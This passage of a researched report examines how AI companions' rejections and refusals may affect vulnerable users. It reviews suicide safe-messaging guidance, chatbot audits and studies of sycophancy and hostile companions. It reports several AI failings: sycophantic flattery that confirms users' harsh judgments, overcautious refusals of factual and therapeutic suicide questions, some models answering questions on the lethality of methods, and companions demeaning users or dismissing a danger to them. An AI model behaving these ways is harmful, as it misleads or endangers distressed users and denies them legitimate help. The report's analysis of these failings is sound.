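| A companion declines a request under a safety rule | No | Partly: one user gets the refusal, but the rule covers everyone | Usually no |
| A company retires a model for everyone | No | No | Yes |

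A companion comes closest to rejecting a user as a person would when it says it is leaving. A message such as "I don't want to talk to you any more" is the kind of direct statement that Scott and colleagues count as clear intent. If the company has decided to ban the user, people did intend the separation, but nobody did if the model merely continued a quarrel the way quarrels in fiction often continue. The loss may also be less real than it sounds, because the user can often start a new chat and find the companion as friendly as ever.

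A safety refusal does not fit the criteria well. The companion turns down a request rather than a person, would turn down the same request from anyone else, and normally remains available afterwards. A refusal fits them better if it permanently ends the conversation or comes with a remark about the user's character.

Retiring a model is more like closing a whole department. Many users may lose something important to them, but the event doesn't meet the criteria of intent or isolated impact, because the company means to end a product rather than reject a person, and thousands of people lose it together.

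An event that doesn't meet the criteria for targeted rejection can still be harmful. Scott and colleagues linked even events without any rejection to suicidal ideation on the same day. The retirement of a model could therefore be a serious loss even if it doesn't predict suicidal ideation the next day, the link that distinguished targeted rejection from other events.

### Is it enough that the user believes it was deliberate?

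A user's sincere belief that a companion had grown tired of her would not have changed the classification, because Scott and colleagues' raters judged intent without hearing how participants felt.

People can be hurt by exclusion even when they don't believe it was intended. In the second Cyberball experiment, participants still found it unpleasant to be left out by players who were supposedly following a script and had no choice. *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in mock job interviews. Ameca, a humanoid robot, interviewed 35 international students in groups of five and selected whom to question by tracking their gaze. Where people stood strongly affected how much attention it gave them.

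Students who got less of the robot's attention felt more ignored (a standardised coefficient of 0.41, where 0 means no association), and those who felt more ignored reported that their needs were less satisfied (−0.70). The share of attention had no significant additional effect on need satisfaction once the analysis accounted for feeling ignored. That feeling rose sharply only when someone received less than about 11% of the robot's attention, roughly half of an equal share in a group of five.

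Arlinghaus and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether people perceive the exclusion. That may be right, but their measures make it look more certain than it is. They asked students whether they had been ignored and then measured needs with items such as a scale from "invisible" to "recognized", which is nearly the same question. They also collected both answers after the interview, so a student who was already unhappy with how it had gone might have answered both more negatively. When asked what had influenced the robot's behaviour more, 22 of the 35 students named where they were standing and only 7 named the content of their answers. Most seem to have had a mundane explanation for the robot's behaviour, and some felt left out anyway.

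Explanations may matter more afterwards, when people decide what the event meant. In *Who Ignores You Matters*, participants tended to read exclusion by a human as dislike and exclusion by a robot as a programming or mechanical problem. This could explain why the job applicants blamed themselves less after an algorithm rejected them. It also suggests that users who think their companion has opinions about them might lose that protection. In Erel and colleagues' study, most excluded participants thought the robots' behaviour was intentional, although they knew the robots were machines, and one wondered whether "something is wrong with me".

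Both leading theories of suicide give a large role to how a person interprets a loss, so a user who believes the companion chose to leave could plausibly suffer some of the harm that a real choice would cause. Nobody has tested this yet. A study could, for example, give attached users different explanations for the same refusal and follow them for several weeks.

### The case for not worrying

A sceptic could reasonably argue from the same experiments that a chatbot's refusal should not be treated like a divorce. Users know that they are talking to software, and when a robot ignores them, they tend to blame the programming. The hurt is also brief. In the pooled Cyberball studies, the gap between excluded and included players had almost halved within about five minutes.

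The claim about knowledge is the weaker half of the argument, because people who knew they were playing with a computer still felt excluded. One participant in Erel and colleagues' study said of the robots, "It's just something, a machine, but it makes you feel things". People also respond when a machine is the one left out. According to Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, the 244 participants in a version of Cyberball tended to bring an excluded AI player back into the game, though they knew it was virtual. The researchers warned that a ball game may not reflect how people behave with real chatbots.

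In conversation, too, knowing that a partner is an AI seems to weaken people's social response without eliminating it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that people felt less close to a partner when it was labelled as AI, but still felt some closeness.

People can also be strongly attached to a companion while clearly understanding what it is. The Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, because its moderators find that it derails conversations about relationships. Yet members wear wedding rings for their AI partners, and coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes in their posts. Some of the posts describe intense grief, though we can't tell from them how common it is. Studies of Replika users after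 an update had similar findings.

Attachment also weakens the point about brevity. Cyberball players don't lose an existing relationship, because the other players are strangers. The game lasts a few minutes, and the researchers then explain what was going on. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year will notice its absence night after night. We can learn very little about how long that hurt would last from how people recover after Cyberball.

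Williams, who invented Cyberball, proposed that exclusion lasting months or years eventually leads to helplessness, alienation, depression and a sense of unworthiness. Those states seem much closer to the ones in theories of suicide than a dip in mood after a game does. But as Hartgerink and colleagues point out, researchers could not ethically produce them in a laboratory, so Cyberball can't study the stage that matters most here. The sceptic is right that the experiments show only brief distress, but they were too short to detect lasting effects.

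### From distress to suicidal behaviour

The experiments support the conclusion that exclusion or rejection by a machine can cause short-term distress, even in people who know that it is a machine. They do not show that it makes suicidal behaviour more likely. They measured outcomes such as mood, self-esteem, a sense of belonging and self-blame, and were not studies of people in a suicidal crisis.

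The rejections in the two bodies of research also differ greatly in severity. Scott and colleagues' raters would surely have discarded a few minutes without the ball as too minor to count. The rejections that the team linked to suicidal behaviour were events like losing a partner or a job. Anyone who combines the two to argue that a companion's rejection can trigger a suicide attempt has to assume that losing the companion is serious enough to belong with those events and affects people in the same way.

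The first assumption is probably false for most users and most refusals, but it could well be true for someone who has few other relationships and relies on the companion every day. Researchers could begin to test it by adding the loss of an AI companion to the events in interviews like Scott and colleagues' and asking raters to score it in light of how much the person depended on the companion. They could then see whether suicidal behaviour became more likely the day after the loss, as it did after targeted rejections such as break-ups and dismissals.

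## What does safe messaging guidance tell a companion to say?

Researchers can't yet say how serious the loss of an AI companion is, but some users will mention suicide to one, and it has to respond. The most established advice on wording is *safe messaging*, which is guidance on communicating about suicide in ways that lower the risk of imitation and encourage people to seek help. It began with newspapers and was not written with chatbots in mind.

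### Imitation after news reports

The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for media professionals, traces imitative suicide to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero dies by suicide after falling in love with a woman he can't have. Several European countries banned the book after a spate of suicides, many by people who had dressed like Werther. A rise in suicides after publicity about suicide is now known as the *Werther effect*.

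The evidence that news stories about suicide can lead to more suicides was anecdotal until the 1970s, when the sociologist David Phillips compared US suicides in months with and without a front-page suicide story. He found 33 months with such a story over 20 years, and suicides rose in 26 of them. If the stories had made no difference, suicides should have risen in about half of the 33 months.

More than 100 studies have followed. In the main meta-analysis, suicides rose by an average of 13% in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's suicide, and suicides by the method described in the coverage rose by about 30%. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales before and after* reports that the analysis covered 31 studies and data from four continents between 1947 and 2016. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, a 13% rise would mean 130 more deaths a month, although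 the added risk to any one reader would be tiny.

The increase usually peaks within three days and levels off after about two weeks. According to the World Health Organization, no matching fall follows. This suggests that the extra deaths would not have happened soon anyway.

These figures cover whole populations, so researchers know how many people died after the coverage but usually not whether those people had seen it. Results also vary greatly from one celebrity's death to another, and most of the studies come from high-income countries. The figures don't measure what happens when suicide comes up in a private conversation, so nobody should apply the 13% to chatbots.

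Young people, people with depression and people who already have suicidal thoughts seem especially vulnerable to the effect of reading about a suicide, which is stronger when the reader resembles the person who died. A companion that told a heartbroken user about someone who had died by suicide after a similar break-up would encourage the user to identify with that person.

### Stories of people who came through

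The *Papageno effect*, the opposite of the Werther effect, is the fall in suicidal thoughts or behaviour that may follow stories about people who survive a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who, like Werther, is disappointed in love. Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears that he has lost his love, and changes his mind when others remind him of alternatives.

*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomised trials of such stories. Suicidal thoughts decreased among people with some vulnerability, though the World Health Organization calls the decrease small. There was too little evidence to tell whether the stories also made people more willing to seek help. Because the trials assigned the stories at random, they are better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of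 newspapers. But they measured suicidal thoughts, and a small drop in those may or may not lead to fewer attempts.

The evidence on deaths is observational. *Is the narrative the message?* reports that suicides declined over time after protective stories, rose after harmful ones and did not change substantially after other stories. The guide also describes a song by the American rapper Logic whose title was the phone number of the national suicide lifeline. During the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the lifeline received over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%). The timing fits a protective effect, but it can't show that the people who called were the ones who would otherwise have died.

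### Do the rules change anything?

Based on this research, the World Health Organization advises journalists to say where to find help, give accurate facts about suicide and tell stories of coping. It advises against describing the method or place, publishing suicide notes, reducing a death to one cause, romanticising suicide or presenting it as a solution to problems.

Such guidelines seem to change what journalists write. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* pooled studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, reports were 56% more likely to educate readers accurately, 33% more likely to leave out the method and 16% more likely to avoid a single-cause explanation. Only three of the 15 studies measured suicides, so the evidence that guidelines save lives is much thinner. In Vienna, the overall suicide rate fell by 20% after guidelines came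 out and sensational reporting then declined. This is encouraging, but it is a before-and-after comparison in one city.

### How #chatsafe was written

The nearest guidance for a conversation with a user in distress is #chatsafe, an Australian project that helps young people communicate safely about suicide on social media. The current edition, *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023), also covers self-harm.

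They used the Delphi method, a way of finding out what a panel of experts agrees on. The work went roughly like this:

1. The researchers collected advice from 149 journal articles, 52 other documents, and discussions with social media companies, policymakers and young people.
2. They turned it into 427 recommendations, each describing one action.
3. Two panels, one of 29 professionals and one of 74 young people, answered "yes", "unsure" or "no" to including each recommendation.
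4. Recommendations with at least 80% support in both panels went into the guidelines. Those that reached 80% in only one panel, or between 70% and 80% in both, went to a second vote.
5. Before voting again, panel members saw the first results. They also voted on 28 new suggestions.

A recommendation supported by 90% of the young people and 75% of the professionals would therefore be considered again, while one supported by 78% and 60% would not. The final guidelines included 191 recommendations.

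The two panels mostly agreed. Professionals were keener to tell young people not to post about self-harm and scars at all, whereas young people favoured asking those who post to take more responsibility, for example by limiting replies. Only 43 of the 74 young people completed both rounds, and they were all at least 17 when they joined. Most of the youth panel (82%) had experience of self-harm or suicide, so they were well placed to judge what is helpful but were not typical of their age group.

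A Delphi study shows what people believe will help, so the advice still has to be tested. *Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention on Young People's Ability* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2023) described a randomised trial with a planned 400 participants aged 16 to 25. For eight weeks, one group would receive #chatsafe posts by text message and the other would receive posts about sexual health. *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* (La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) reported that the results were awaiting publication as of October 2026.

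Even a clear success would leave a lot open, because the trial tests posts based on the original 2018 guidelines rather than the new edition, and its main outcome is how safely participants communicate about suicide, measured by a questionnaire the researchers wrote themselves. An earlier pilot found that young people became more willing to intervene and more confident about doing so. But it had no control group, and only 189 of the 507 people recruited completed all three surveys.

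### From publication to conversation

Most of the media rules have a fairly natural equivalent in one-to-one conversation. The example replies in this table do not come from the guides.

| Rule for the media | In a conversation | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Don't present suicide as a solution | Take the pain seriously without agreeing that death would fix it | "You want this to stop hurting. There are other ways to get there, and people who can help tonight." |
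| Don't romanticise suicide | Never treat death as a reunion, a sacrifice or proof of love | "I'm stepping out of the story. I'm an AI, and dying would not bring us together." |
| Don't give a single cause | Acknowledge the event, then ask about the rest of the person's life | "The break-up sounds awful. What else has been going on?" |
| Don't describe methods or places | Don't name, compare or assess them, even in fiction | "I won't go into that. Are you safe right now?" |
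| Don't publish suicide notes | Don't write or polish a goodbye message | "Let's write to your brother instead and ask him to ring you." |
| Say where to find help | Offer one or two services that work where the user lives | "You can call or text 988 now. Shall we plan what you'll say?" |
| Tell stories of coping | Talk about how people get through a crisis, including this user | "You got through a night like this in March. What helped?" |

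The rule against romanticising suicide matters more for companions than for newspapers, because a companion can go beyond making someone else's death sound beautiful and play a lover who is waiting for the user after death. The guides don't discuss reunion with a fictional partner, but such a scene makes death look both romantic and like a solution to loneliness. A companion should therefore leave the role-play when a user starts to connect the story with their own death.

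The World Health Organization's example of a misleading single cause is a break-up. Naming a break-up as the only reason for a suicide is inaccurate, and readers who have just been through one may identify with the person who died. In a conversation, the user often supplies the single cause, for example by saying that there is no point in living because she left. The companion can say that the loss hurts, without arguing about how much the break-up matters, and ask about sleep, work, money or friends. The answers may also reveal a problem that someone can help with this week.

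It can be harder to avoid presenting suicide as a solution, because many models tend to be sycophantic. If a user says that everyone would be better off without him, a reply that agrees he has become a burden confirms one of the beliefs that Joiner's theory links to suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that skilled clinicians acknowledge such pain and gently question the belief, for instance by offering to look at the evidence with the patient.

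A companion should still talk about danger, even though it is barred from discussing methods. Clinicians often help a patient write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping, supportive people, emergency contacts, and ways to put distance between the person and anything they might use to harm themselves. A companion can encourage that distance, or suggest that a friend help with it, without describing or comparing methods. If it changes the subject as soon as a user mentions danger, it follows the media rule but misses a chance to make the next few hours safer.

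The World Health Organization advises journalists who point people to help to mention only a few services, because a long list can overwhelm people, and to check that the contact details work. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz collected examples of how leading chatbots replied to users at risk. One reply listed three crisis services and an international directory, then added friends, relatives, therapists and spiritual leaders. Another was a short refusal with a web link. The long reply is warmer, but it leaves someone in crisis to choose among many options, and the short one gives them little reason to click the link.

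The World Health Organization recommends "died by suicide" over "committed suicide", which implies a crime, and advises against calling attempts "successful" or "unsuccessful". It also recommends stating facts without repeating the myths they correct, because people tend to remember the myth. A companion could say that a suicidal crisis often passes, without first mentioning the belief that suicidal people stay suicidal for ever.

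### Does asking about suicide do harm?

The World Health Organization (WHO) states that talking openly about suicide doesn't lead someone to take their life, and that it can give them other options or time to reconsider. People often avoid asking because they fear putting the idea into someone's head. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, by Campbell, Babb and colleagues, cites earlier research that reached the same conclusion as the WHO about young people, who often welcome the conversation.

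It is hard to prove that asking about suicide is harmless, because suicide attempts are rare. Imagine a study that asks 1,000 people about suicide and doesn't ask another 1,000. If 1% of the second group attempted suicide over the next few months, and asking raised the risk by 30%, there would be 13 attempts in the first group and 10 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, researchers have not found the harm people fear, and not asking may leave someone who wants to talk without an opening.

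The #chatsafe workshops offer some weaker reassurance. La Sala and colleagues held nine workshops, in which 107 young people spent about six hours learning about safe communication and designing posts about suicide and self-harm. Nearly two thirds had had suicidal thoughts at some point. The researchers recorded no adverse events, but 20 participants didn't complete both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Discussing suicide in a room with trained staff is also quite different from answering a question alone at night.

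The 2018 #chatsafe guidelines advised asking directly about suicide, but the new edition does not, because neither panel supported the advice strongly enough. Robinson and colleagues still included an explanation that asking is not unsafe, and made clear that the panels had not endorsed it. They suggest that recommendations may fall short of the required support because they don't suit most situations. For example, a 17-year-old who asks a stranger online about suicide may not know what to do if the answer is yes.

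A companion that asks a user about suicide needs a plan for when the answer is yes. Crisis hotlines use an approach called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which Saltz and Leibowicz describe as the mental health equivalent of CPR. The helper asks about suicide, encourages the person to accept help and connects them with it. A companion that can only ask leaves the user without help after a painful disclosure.

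When a companion asks about suicide, the question should be plain and easy to answer truthfully. "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" is better than "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?", which prompts the person to say no. The companion also shouldn't repeat the question every few messages, because someone who has already answered may feel that it is going through a checklist and stop answering honestly.

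### How chatbots have answered suicidal users

Audits suggest that chatbots have been better at recognising an explicit crisis than at staying useful during one. Most published results come from models that companies have since replaced, so they are better evidence of recurring problems than of how current products behave.

Campbell and colleagues put the same questions to general chatbots in spring 2023 and summer 2024. They wrote the prompts in a relaxed style and framed them as questions about someone else, because teenagers often ask about "a friend" when they mean themselves. They assessed the answers' content and used software to analyse their tone. The later answers were deeper, more accurate and more likely to emphasise the 988 lifeline. However, the set of chatbots changed between rounds, so the study does not directly compare the same products over time.

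Saltz and Leibowicz summarise several 2025 audits of model behaviour. In one, Santos and colleagues tested whether six models took five actions chosen by four licensed mental health professionals: acknowledging the risk, expressing empathy, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking. The models did well on many of these, but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

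Judd and colleagues applied the same five criteria to longer conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. As simulated users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to continue. Clinicians recommend nearly the opposite, and a user who has just disclosed more could easily take the change as withdrawal. The study tested only one model, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to commercial companions.

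A study by McBain and colleagues at RAND compared how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide that varied in risk. All three were fairly consistent when the risk was very low or very high, but much less so in between. Gemini declined to answer even some factual questions about suicide statistics. ChatGPT was too restrictive on some questions and too permissive on others. It avoided questions about therapeutic help, including one about good online resources for people with suicidal thoughts. Yet both ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about the lethality of methods, which breaks one of the clearest rules in safe messaging.

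OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and Anthropic has reported similar difficulties. Reviewers at Common Sense Media who posed as teenagers found that chatbots handled explicit statements better than warning signs that emerged gradually. This is a serious problem for companions, because users may talk to them for months and reveal a crisis little by little. A filter that checks one message at a time will catch a direct statement of intent but may miss a user who stops mentioning friends in May, gives away a guitar in June and says in July that things will soon be easier for everyone.

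The scoring in these audits also leaves out much of safe messaging. Suppose a companion replies: "You're thinking about dying, and I'm so sorry. Anyone would feel that way after what she did. Please call 988 and tell your sister. Do you want to keep talking?" This reply meets all five of the criteria that Santos and colleagues used, because it acknowledges the risk, shows empathy, encourages help, names a resource and invites more conversation. But it also presents suicidal thoughts as the normal result of a break-up. A better audit would also score what a reply implies about suicide, and would do so across a long conversation.

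### Where the guidance stops

The World Health Organization wrote its guide mainly for journalists, but also hopes to reach others who speak publicly about suicide. Robinson and colleagues wrote theirs for young people talking to one another on social media. A companion falls between the two. Each conversation is private, but one model may give similar replies to thousands of people in crisis, so a poorly worded default reply can reach as many people as a bad headline, without an editor seeing it.

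Suicide prevention organisations have been slow to cover AI in at least some of their general advice. Niederkrotenthaler and Reidenberg's *Suicide and The Role of The Media*, a brief for the International Association for Suicide Prevention, recommends stories of recovery and refers readers to the World Health Organization and #chatsafe, but does not mention AI. In March 2026, Partnership on AI, which is not a suicide prevention body, held a workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicide. Participants wanted shared best practices for chatbots before, during and after a crisis, but the workshop ended with only plans to develop them.

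According to Saltz and Leibowicz, in February 2026 Anthropic used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to trigger a crisis banner in Claude. Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's approach for ChatGPT combined empathy and calming exercises with referrals. These approaches can't all be best for the same user. Safe messaging guidance doesn't settle which one is, because it was written for news coverage, where there is no conversation to continue or end.

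The guidance is least helpful when the companion has caused the hurt. Journalists report on other people's losses, and a friend who follows #chatsafe is usually trying to help with a problem that began elsewhere. The trial's posts teach young people how to leave a conversation about suicide, but mainly so that helpers can look after themselves. A companion doesn't get exhausted, so it can't give that reason for leaving.

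A user might say that life isn't worth living because her companion has refused to say that it loves her. Under safe messaging guidance, the companion should ask her about suicide, avoid treating the refusal as the whole explanation for how she feels, and help her reach someone. The guidance doesn't cover whether the companion should repeat the refusal, soften it or apologise. She may feel rejected again if it only gives her a phone number. But if it takes the refusal back, she may learn that she can change its answer by talking about suicide.

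## How should a companion disagree or refuse?

When a companion's refusal upsets someone, giving in can leave them more alone, because distressed users often want the companion to confirm a harsh judgment of themselves or the people around them. Many chatbots already tend to give in. This is a form of *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, which makes conversations pleasant.

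### Flattery after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' actions. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models' responses cleared them of fault in 51% of cases.

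On a second set of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or self-harm, 47% of the replies that took a clear side endorsed the statement. That rate makes the models look a little worse than they were, because a typical model took a clear side only about 1,400 times. If each model answered the full set, it explicitly endorsed roughly one statement in ten.

Two experiments then tested how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read an AI reply that either sided with them or agreed with the people who thought they were wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real dispute from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to.

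| Effect of flattery, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise, put things right or change | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still present when people discussed their own lives. Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason participants were less willing to make up.

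"Dependence" in the paper's title is a strong word for what Cheng and colleagues measured, which was whether people said they would come back after a single session. They also measured intentions to apologise rather than apologies. Both experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. A group that talked to no chatbot would have helped to separate these effects.

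Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so their experiments can't show how flattery affects someone in crisis. But it could plausibly do harm. In O'Connor and Kirtley's model, feeling connected to others makes someone who feels trapped less likely to become suicidal. If a companion's flattery makes someone even slightly less likely to ring their sister after a row, it may weaken that protection when they need it.

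Companies can end up with a sycophantic model without wanting one, because users like flattery and training often draws on what users like. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's own rules already discouraged. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not aim to optimise for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That is a sensible aim, but even if a company sincerely holds it, training on thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery.

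### When the companion is hostile

Some companions have the opposite fault. *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 complaints posted on six social media platforms between January 2023 and August 2024. The study excluded quarrels that users wanted as part of a role-play and kept those they described as distressing or unacceptable.

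The largest group, 37 posts, mostly concerned discrimination or exclusion. One companion told a lesbian user that it would be better if she tried being bisexual. Another told a user who said she was a woman that she was not a real one. Another 23 posts involved contempt or a display of power, and 21 involved neglect of the user's safety. In one of those 21, a user with an injured hand said they were about to pass out, and the companion, playing a nurse, told them not to worry.

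These companions attacked the user as a person or dismissed a possible danger, which is quite different from disagreeing with a user's account of a quarrel. Someone who already feels like a burden could take such an attack as confirmation. A companion can say "I think you may have misread her message" to almost anyone, but it should never judge a user's worth, whatever character it is playing.

We can't tell from the posts how common such behaviour is, because people rarely post about uneventful chats. Some of the complaints were also fairly mild. One user felt attacked when her virtual husband brought up her karaoke and whiskey in an argument. A model will write roughly that kind of line if it continues a marital quarrel the way fiction does.

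To see how people deal with these conflicts, Xiao and colleagues built a browser extension called Minion and gave it to 22 experienced companion users for a week. They wrote 40 conflict scenarios for participants to act out on Character.AI and Talkie, another companion app. When a participant pressed a help button, Minion suggested four replies, ranging from gentle persuasion to setting a boundary or appealing to a rule.

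Participants mixed softer and harder approaches. They often tried to explain themselves first, as they might with a person, and found it tiring to repeat the same boundary. Some conflicts persisted, especially when the companion's persona or the platform's rules kept producing the same behaviour. The study used staged conflicts and did not measure whether Minion's suggestions worked, so it is better evidence of what people try than of what helps.

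In one example, a user's AI boyfriend criticises her for wearing a short skirt, and Minion suggests that she offer to dress "a bit more conservatively" as a compromise. This is a little worrying, because no one gains anything if a woman appeases software about her clothes, and she may carry the habit into a relationship with a person. Xiao and colleagues themselves conclude that such tools should prominently offer ways to set boundaries or leave, instead of scripting ways to accommodate the companion, and that platforms, rather than users, should deal with the serious harms.

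They argue mainly that a companion can't do its part in a negotiation, because it risks nothing in a quarrel, may forget what it and the user agreed, and will apologise on request without anyone becoming accountable. The forgetting, at least, has a technical remedy. If a user asks a companion never to comment on her weight, the software can store that instruction and add it to every later conversation. Without this, an apology for such a comment is worth very little, because the companion may make the comment again.

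### The case against abrupt refusals

A companion sometimes has to refuse, for example when a user asks it to compare methods of suicide. The refusal protects the user from dangerous information, but its wording and timing could also harm them.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term *abrupt refusal secondary harm* for the psychological harm that follows when a chatbot suddenly breaks off an emotional conversation for safety reasons. For example, a user may spend an hour describing a trauma to what feels like a sympathetic listener, then write one sentence that triggers a filter and get a stock message with a phone number. Ni and Yang think this can leave people feeling ashamed or abandoned, and less willing to look for help elsewhere.

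Ni and Yang's article is a viewpoint that offers a hypothesis and reports no trial. It has little evidence that the harm exists. The central case is one anonymised post from the Chinese social network RedNote, whose writer had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. Ni and Yang also cite earlier interviews in which users called guardrails "unpleasant" and "limiting". The rest of the argument is an analogy with therapy, where a sudden ending without transition counts as abandonment.

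The analogy is reasonable but limited. As they acknowledge, a chatbot and its user have no shared treatment goals, and no professional is accountable for the conversation. The users most likely to trigger a filter are also already in distress, so finding them worse off than other users wouldn't show that the refusals harmed them.

Ni and Yang propose to replace the sudden cut-off with a *Compassionate Completion Standard*, which has ten steps:

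1. Before any crisis, the chatbot explains that it is an AI with safety rules and will speak up if one of them applies.
2. When it detects a risk, it slows the conversation down without stopping it.
3. It acknowledges the user's distress.
4. It explains the limit in plain language and asks how that feels to hear.
5. It offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a trusted person or a call to a helpline.
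6. It responds to the strength of the user's emotion in a steady, caring tone.
7. It takes responsibility for the limit, making clear that the user did nothing wrong.
8. It plans the next step with the user.
9. It checks that the plan suits them.
10. It sums up what they have done and says how they can pick up the conversation later.

Much of this is good manners, and the seventh step seems especially useful. Ni and Yang's sample line for it is "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." A user who hears that has less reason to take the refusal personally, since people tend to blame themselves less for a rejection when they attribute it to a machine.

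Other parts need more thought. Ten steps are a lot for someone in immediate danger, who should hear about urgent help straight away rather than at step five. One sample line offers to proceed "within what's safe for both of us", as if the software could also get hurt. The last step invites the user back to the chatbot, which could encourage the reliance that Cheng and colleagues worry about. Ni and Yang recognise a further risk themselves, that a gentler refusal might prolong a dangerous conversation, and they want randomised trials to check for it. (Ni founded a company that works on AI in education and mental health, though the article promotes no product.)

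Such a trial would not be hard to design. A company could have the model refuse the same requests for everyone, randomly vary the wording of the refusal, and see which version leads more people to contact a friend or a helpline.

### A change of model in mid-conversation

A company can also avoid a flat refusal by switching the conversation to another model, as ChatGPT does with some sensitive conversations. In September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was moving their emotional conversations to a different model without telling them. Someone who has just described a terrible day may take a suddenly more formal reply to mean that they said too much. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, users of other companions complained that deleted messages stopped them from responding to a hurtful remark, and that a deleted conversation felt like losing a shared history.

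OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an updated version of GPT-5 produced about 80% fewer replies that broke the company's guidelines on emotional reliance. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, the new version followed the guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous one. Clinicians judged that the new version gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in such conversations.

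These are large improvements by OpenAI's own standards, and a decent reason for the company to prefer the newer model. But they come from comparing the two models' replies, which doesn't show how switching models halfway through a painful conversation affects a user. We therefore can't tell from them whether routing does more good than harm. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that there is often no single best answer.

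Telling the user about the switch would take only a couple of sentences. The new model's first message could begin, "A different model is answering now because of the topic, so I may sound different. You haven't done anything wrong." Some users would still dislike the switch, but they wouldn't have to guess why it happened.

### Repair after a rupture

Psychotherapists call a breakdown in their working relationship with a patient a *rupture*. It may show up as tension, mistrust or stalled progress. *Repair* means the steps that restore the relationship. As Ni and Yang describe it, the therapist acknowledges the rupture, accepts how the patient feels about it, admits their own part in it and respects the patient's choices about what to do next.

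A 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, which Ni and Yang cite, pooled 11 studies and found a moderate correlation of about 0.3 between repairing ruptures and how well patients did. Repair would statistically account for about 9% of the differences in how well patients did. It may not cause all of that, since patients who are already improving are probably easier to make up with. The studies also concerned human therapists, and Xiao and colleagues' doubts about whether software can be a party to repair apply here too.

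A companion can still copy the listening and explaining involved in repair. To do this without becoming sycophantic, it has to separate a user's feelings from their beliefs. "I'm lonely" reports a feeling, which the companion should not dispute, whereas "Nobody has ever cared about me" is a claim about other people and may be wrong. The two are easy to confuse because people also phrase beliefs as feelings, as in "I feel that everyone hates me."

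OpenAI's published example of a reply to a frightened user separates his fear from his false belief quite well. The user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model takes his fear seriously and says he is clearly under a lot of stress, but it tells him that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It then offers a calming exercise and asks which part frightens him most.

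The same distinction helps with a user who says that life isn't worth living because her companion has refused to say it loves her. Only repeating the refusal would treat her despair as an attempt to bargain. The companion can apologise for the hurt without taking back the answer: "I'm sorry that hurt you. I'm an AI, so it wouldn't be honest to say I love you, and that has nothing to do with what you're worth. Are you having thoughts of suicide?"

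### Three replies to one message

Suppose a woman has just quarrelled with her sister. She tells her companion that it is the only one who cares about her, and asks it to agree that everyone else is worthless. The three replies below are illustrations that nobody has tested on users.

| What the line responds to | Flattering reply | Cold reply | Sound reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quarrel | "I know exactly how you feel. She was so cruel to you." | "I'm sorry you are experiencing difficulties." | "That sounds like an awful fight. No wonder you feel alone tonight." |
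| "Everyone else is worthless" | "You're right. None of them deserve you." | "I can't agree with negative statements about other people." | "I don't think everyone else is worthless, so I won't say it." |
| "You're the only one who cares" | "I care more than any of them ever will." | "I am a language model and do not have feelings." | "I'm glad you could tell me. I'm an AI, though, and you deserve people on your side too." |
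| Possible danger | "Forget them. Stay here with me." | "If you are in crisis, call 988." | "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" |

The flattering reply starts by blaming the sister, although the companion has heard only one side and can't know how the user feels. The cold reply could answer almost any message. The sound reply mentions the fight and the loneliness without saying who started the fight.

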